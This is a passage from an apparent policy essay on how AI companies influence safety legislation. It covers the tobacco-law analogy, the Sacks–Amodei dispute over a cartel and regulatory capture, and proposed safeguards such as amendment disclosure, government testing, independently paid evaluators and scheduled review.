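Smoking also kept falling, from about one American adult in five in 2009 to about one in nine by the early 2020s. The law probably caused only part of this decline, because smoking had been falling for decades, cigarette taxes rose in 2009, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes. But the decline reduced Philip Morris's sales, so supporting the law did not protect the company from its main purpose of reducing smoking.

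Not every provision of the law favoured Philip Morris. The law banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, and the leading menthol brand was Newport, made by Lorillard, which had opposed the law. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, but the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Philip Morris also did not always cooperate with its new regulator. In 2015, it joined its rivals in suing the FDA over the approval of packaging changes.

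If the law protected Marlboro and also reduced smoking, it fit what Yandle called an alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, and the public still gained. An AI safety law can likewise be useful even if a developer has a commercial interest in it. Tobacco differs from AI in that independent scientists had established the harm from smoking by 2009, so Congress did not need Philip Morris to tell it whether cigarettes were dangerous.

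### How far the results apply to AI

Averages across thousands of companies are a poor guide to what any one frontier developer can achieve, because so few frontier developers exist. A single letter from Anthropic or OpenAI may have more influence than a typical business comment, because few others have experience training the newest models. Each developer also has more at stake than a typical firm and less reason to leave the lobbying to others.

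Expertise outside the companies is also scarcer in AI. The EPA employs its own scientists and has regulated some pollutants for decades, yet a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. State legislators know much less about frontier models than the EPA knows about pollutants, and they have fewer people to ask. If legislators rely on outside drafts when they lack staff, as Hertel-Fernandez found, company advice should affect AI laws more than pollution rules. But the businesses that commented on federal AI policy cited little evidence, so their influence may come more from reputation than from data.

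Disagreement among developers should reduce their influence. Firms mostly faced no organised opposition on the EPA's air pollution rules, whereas Anthropic opposed a liability bill in Illinois that OpenAI supported. If a developer exaggerates the cost of a rule, a competitor that already follows it may contradict the claim. This protection fails when developers agree, as many do on federal preemption.

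The largest difference is that legislatures, not agencies, have made most of the decisions on AI safety. An agency must answer significant comments and give reasons that a court can review, whereas a legislature can accept a company's amendment without explanation. A legislature can also replace a bill's entire text at the last moment, as New York did with the RAISE Act. Late requests may therefore matter more for AI laws than the rulemaking studies suggest, and leave less evidence. The studies of Congress and of model bills are a closer comparison, although Anthropic's draft federal bill is so far the only complete text from a frontier developer that researchers could compare with later legislation.

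The rulemaking studies will become more relevant as agencies start to write detailed AI safety rules. California's new commission will write standards for AI safety, and under the FRONTIER Act, the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If these bodies publish only their drafts and the comments on them, researchers will again have no record of the meetings held before the drafts were published.

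## Conflict of interest: the arguments and the safeguards

Whether legislators were right to listen to a company depends on what they could have learned elsewhere and how far the company's interests distort its advice. Studies of influence can show who changed a law, but they can't answer this question.

### Who knows enough to write the rules

Companies know more than anyone else about the models they build. In the debate that Chalfant collected, Vivek Chilukuri said this knowledge covers the abilities that emerge in new models, how well tests work, and advances in training. Nathan Leamer went further and called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI without working closely with its builders. He runs Build American AI, the affiliate of Leading the Future that campaigns for a single federal law.

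Jeff Hauser replied that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". In his view, American companies exist to enrich their shareholders, so legislators should disregard any claim that they act for the public.

Hauser and Leamer disagree about who should draft the law. But Hauser doesn't object to companies supplying information, and Leamer accepts that academics, officials and voters should also have a say. Knowing how a model works gives a developer no special authority on how large a fine should be, or how much proof a judge should need before stopping a model. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic gave both technical and policy advice. It claimed that developers cannot specify every test before a long training run, a technical point that other developers could confirm or dispute. It also asked for limits on fines before any harm occurred, which was a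 policy judgement.

Hauser's rule also has a drawback, because legislators who refuse companies' wording may write clauses that do not work. The final text of SB 1047 seems to have excluded cheaply modified copies of a model by mistake. A developer's lawyers would probably notice such an error, but might not report it if it helped their client.

Chilukuri wanted government to build its own expertise, and he complained that campaign money and the revolving door had undermined trust between officials and companies. His argument therefore supports relying on companies as a temporary measure, while officials learn to check what companies tell them.

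### Sacks, Amodei and the charge of a cartel

Members of the Trump administration have long suspected AI companies of wanting regulation to keep competitors out. Vice President JD Vance suggested this in Paris in February 2025, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's (2025) *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He held the company "principally responsible" for the wave of state regulation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

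Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's role. Advocacy groups sponsored California's two bills. Anthropic asked for a narrower version of the first and endorsed the second only after its last amendments.

The dispute grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower AI development and for outside evaluators to work permanently inside each lab. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying regulation would work best because it would also cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

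Sacks, who now co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, answered on 13 September in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told the companies to go ahead and slow down, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and needed no one's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and of seeking an approval process that would override product liability. If they refused to slow down without new regulation, he would regard their proposal as another attempt at regulatory capture.

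The cartel charge has some substance. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, customers usually pay more, even if the competitors had a good reason. Amodei acknowledged the legal problem, writing that it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government mediated the talks, according to a Townhall column by Erick Erickson. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, although it too proposes a way to hold safety talks.

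But Sacks's own remedy has the same problem. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it", which would be an agreement between competitors to limit production. If each company decided alone, the first to slow down could lose customers to the other. A law binding both would remove that risk without letting them set the terms in private.

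Sacks's supporters also argue that regulation would shut out startups. Erickson's column says that a large company can absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a startup cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. This argument, known as raising rivals' costs, fails if the law exempts startups, as the revenue thresholds in California's and Illinois's laws mostly do. The column also presents a threshold based on model size as an advantage for Anthropic, but only companies above the threshold have to comply. By Erickson's account, Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column. The column gives the wrong day for Sacks's post, so its other facts need checking too.

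Fortune (2026) answered Sacks by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation would ruin the AI industry, but it does not address the worry about competition, because an industry can thrive with only a few firms in it.

The companies' record is a better reply, since Google, Meta and OpenAI tried to defeat SB 1047 and Anthropic asked for changes that would have made it cheaper to comply with. However, Anthropic's interests may have changed since 2024. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says that Anthropic is now winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down.

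Sacks's side has a stronger case on open models. A company that lets anyone download its models cannot monitor or recall the copies, so a rule requiring it to do so would stop even a rich company from releasing models this way. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. A rule against them could protect the public, Anthropic's business or both, depending on how dangerous the models are, and legislators would probably ask Anthropic about that danger too.

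The complaint about product liability fits OpenAI, which backed a liability shield in Illinois, much better than Anthropic, which opposed it.

Sacks has interests of his own. He made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests. Sacks's investments and Anthropic's business are reasons to check each side's arguments, but they don't refute them.

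### Whether a regulator would be captured too

Metcalf warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025; abstract on the Longterm Wiki) that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, which he defines as the use of economic or political power to turn regulations into a source of unjust enrichment. That definition fits a licensing scheme that keeps out rivals better than it fits a law that is too weak, the outcome feared by most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. The potential for capture is a reason to design AI laws carefully, but it does not show that companies have captured one.

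Dean Ball makes a more specific case against a central AI regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He expects such an agency to defer to the labs because they would know more than it did. But he worries at least as much about capture by other groups. By his account, technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades, whereas advanced AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who have a lot of political power. A single agency would give them one place to lobby for protection. They might, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. Capture could then harm the regulated companies by making the rules too strict.

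Ball would instead have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to join would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return nobody could sue it over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete, so they could try different methods and adopt new technology faster than a government agency.

One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. *Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical study of competing private regulators, suggests that the design of such safeguards matters a great deal, because some incentives would do harm. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which advocates a market of independent oversight bodies, so his position deserves the same scrutiny as a company's.

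Ball thinks legislatures should settle disputes between interest groups, because such disputes are political. But legislatures can also be captured, and unlike federal agencies, they do not have to explain why they accept an amendment.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson gives capture as one reason to write few new technology laws. He would rely on general rules that apply to everyone, such as those on negligence, fraud and contracts. Sacks similarly prefers product liability. General rules give an industry fewer details to bargain over, but courts mostly apply them after the harm, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Companies can also lobby to change them, as OpenAI did when it supported the liability shield.

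### Talk of extinction and present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from existing dangers, such as armies' use of AI to kill people. She made the argument in an Associated Press article, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. The article also names surveillance, hacking and the environmental effects of data centres as neglected subjects.

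Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. These are reasonable answers to the suspicion that the companies became concerned about safety only just before selling shares to the public, but they don't address Shoker's complaint about priorities.

The public can worry about several dangers at once. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how anger about data centres merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, and strengthened the demand for regulation. California legislators also passed bills on deepfakes and data transparency in the same year as SB 1047. But legislators have limited time, so one subject could still crowd out another. Researchers could test this by counting the hearings on surveillance or military AI before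 and after a wave of warnings about extinction.

The AI Now Institute, by contrast, argues that governments' interest in existential risk brought them closer to the industry. Most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. The British and American AI safety institutes, for example, developed some of their testing standards with firms such as Scale AI.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a loop in which safety research can help companies avoid binding rules. Companies present their safety tests as rigorous, which makes voluntary commitments based on those tests look sufficient. Companies also say the science of testing is too young for detailed laws, as Anthropic did in its letter on SB 1047 and OpenAI did in a 2023 submission. This argument justifies more research, which companies often help to fund. The research makes the tests look more rigorous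 still, and legislators keep waiting to pass binding rules.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and a company could sincerely believe that its tests are the best available but not yet good enough to write into law. Later events support only part of Yew and Judge's argument. Voluntary safety plans did not prevent regulation, since California, New York and Illinois have turned them into legal duties. But developers still decide most of what the plans contain, which is the kind of control Yew and Judge expected companies to keep.

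Some people who fear extinction also think the companies are diverting attention, in this case from stricter measures against that risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's will to act. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* makes a related point about timing. Amodei wants laws to require transparency first and add stricter rules once there is more evidence, because he fears overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater". Yet he expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two, and SB 53 passed almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. If his forecast is right, the stricter rules will probably come too late.

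### Whether motives matter

Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, and The American Conservative allows that he may have some good intentions, but both object to letting him set the terms. Sacks adds that a company can have selfish reasons to be careful, since customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack could lead to enormous lawsuits.

A company's motive matters little when others can check its advice. Anthropic's suggestion that developers publish redacted safety frameworks would be just as good or bad if a trade association had made it. Motive matters more when legislators have to trust the company, as when it says a test is impractical but will not show its results. It also matters when a law leaves decisions to the company. Under SB 53, a developer that cares about safety and one that does not could write very different frameworks and both comply.

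Even a sincere adviser can be biased, because people often persuade themselves that what is good for their company is good for everyone. A chief executive also has to satisfy investors. Critics can therefore challenge a company's advice without showing that it was insincere. For example, they could ask Anthropic to correct the preemption clause in its draft federal bill without proving that the company meant the clause to favour it.

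For most amendments, then, legislators need ways to check a company's claims and to hear from people who disagree, but they do not need to know what the company really wants. Wei and colleagues suggest possible remedies for many of the channels of influence they identified, but they present these as a starting point and call for more research. They suggest no remedy for some channels, such as officials' tendency to agree with people like themselves.

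### Publishing who asked for each amendment

The official analysis of SB 53 did not identify which opponents had obtained which late changes. A legislature could require a bill's author to publish, with each amendment, the names of everyone who had asked for it and any wording they had supplied. This would show who else had wanted the change, though it would not prove that their request caused it.

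The European Parliament has part of such a system. Under rules it adopted in 2023, members who lead work on a bill must list the organisations and people that gave them input. The list does not link anyone to a particular change, so a similar list in California would not have shown who got the audits removed from SB 53.

Alexander Love's study of federal rules found that agencies often cited comments that had not changed the text. A legislator who had to name sources might similarly name everyone who wrote in. Companies could also conceal their role by working through a trade association or a friendly legislator. The rule would work better if it covered private meetings and required associations to say which members had pushed for a request.

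### Balanced advisory committees

Balanced advisory committees are one way to keep officials from hearing mostly from one side. Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has required US agencies to balance the points of view on the committees that advise them, and generally to hold their meetings in public. The law does not apply to committees that advise a state legislature.

Independent advice has had mixed results so far in AI policy. Governor Newsom's expert group gave independent advice on outside evaluation, but later bargaining removed audits from SB 53. In the EU, independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, but campaigners complained that the largest developers had better access to them.

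Balance therefore depends on both who sits on the committee and whether its members have equal access to information and to each draft. A legislature could also promise to explain in writing why it rejected a recommendation. Such a promise would have made it harder to drop the audits quietly.

### The government's own testers

Officials who can test models themselves do not have to rely on a developer's claims. The United States has had a small testing agency, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since 2023. Companies submit models to it voluntarily. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the agency, told the Associated Press that the companies now calling for oversight are not asking for more of it from CAISI and would rather choose their own evaluators.

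The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make CAISI's tests compulsory before a model's release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not have blocked a model, and a developer could have released it if the agency missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. A small budget for the agency would therefore let a company avoid scrutiny without openly opposing the law.

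Ball thinks Congress might well underfund a regulator even if both parties supported it. He cites the office that enforces export controls on AI chips, which lacks money and uses outdated computers. But he also reports that the British and American institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable staff, so expertise is within the government's reach.

The British institute often does not publish its test results or say whether companies acted on them, according to Yew and Judge. Secrecy can be necessary if a test reveals how to build a weapon, but legislators cannot check a company's claims against results they never see. One solution would be to let a few legislators and their staff read the results in confidence.

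### Paying for experts on the other side

Economic theory suggests that a decision-maker learns more from advisers with opposite biases, but the opponents of AI companies usually have less money and less data. Public funding could help with the lack of money.

California already does this in energy regulation. Its Public Advocates Office argues for customers when utilities want to raise their prices, and the state can make utilities pay the costs of outside groups that contribute usefully to a decision. California's electricity is still expensive, but that is weak evidence about whether the system works, since prices might have been higher without it.

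Research funding from AI developers can create a conflict of interest. Yew and Judge point out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to "independent researchers". They also recall that after the 2007 crash, a financial industry association paid professors to comment on proposed reforms, and most of the comments opposed the changes. The state could avoid this problem by collecting a levy from developers and distributing the money itself, so that no company could choose who received its money.

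Critics of an AI developer would need information as well as money. In a dispute over electricity prices, the other side can demand the utility's records, but critics of an AI developer have no similar right to its test results. Wei and colleagues suggest guaranteeing academics access to data and computing power so they could challenge a developer's claims with their own experiments.

### Limits on moves between labs and government

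Officials who hope to work for a lab may go easy on it, and former officials can sell their valuable contacts. In a 2012 study, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about a quarter of their revenue when that senator left office.

The usual remedy is a waiting period. Former senators, for example, may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office. Such rules tend to restrict direct contact but not other kinds of influence. France barred Cédric O from lobbying former colleagues, but the ban did not stop him from advising Mistral.

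Stricter rules would exclude some of the few people who understand frontier models, because many of them have worked for a developer. Stosz moved from CAISI to Transluce, an evaluator that has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A ban on joining any organisation with ties to the labs would have kept him from a job in which he publicly questions the labs' plans. Wei and colleagues also recommend checking officials for conflicts of interest, training ethics offices in AI, and making government jobs more attractive. Better pay would reduce the temptation to leave without shutting out people who know the subject.

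### Evaluators whom the lab neither chooses nor pays

An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Yew and Judge compare such evaluators with credit rating agencies before the 2007 crash, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

Amodei's plan would give evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops inside each lab. That would help them find problems, but the lab would still decide whom to let in. He named METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the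 consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture has a much more direct reason than METR to please Anthropic.

The best evidence for separating evaluators from the companies they examine comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the regulator, which randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Under this system, auditors reported much more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution.

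The same system would be harder to set up for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, but Andrew Strait, who recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that no universal standards exist for testing AI systems. Gujarat also had many auditors, and random assignment achieves little if only one or two organisations can do the work. ChinaTalk's programme refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". Until there are more evaluators, a regulator could at least pay them itself and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, the developer would hire its own evaluator.

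### Scheduled review of the law

AI laws can become outdated quickly. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover smaller firms, because computing power gets cheaper. A threshold can also miss new kinds of models. He argues that several thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, although these were clearly at the frontier. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend regulating large developers instead of particular models, which would avoid some of these problems but not all.

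A fixed date for review makes legislators reconsider such choices even if no company asks them to. It would also make Amodei's two-stage plan more credible, since the stricter second stage would have a deadline. SB 53 includes a modest version of this, a yearly review of its definitions, but the legislature can ignore the resulting advice.

Texas uses a stronger method for its state agencies, most of which close after about 12 years unless legislators renew them. An expiry date forces legislators to decide, but it would also let opponents of an AI safety law end it just by blocking its renewal.

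Legislators could use this to the public's advantage by putting the expiry date on the parts of a law that companies want most. The June 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act came close to doing so. Its preemption clause would have lasted three years, and companies would have had to persuade Congress to renew it. The July version dropped the time limit.
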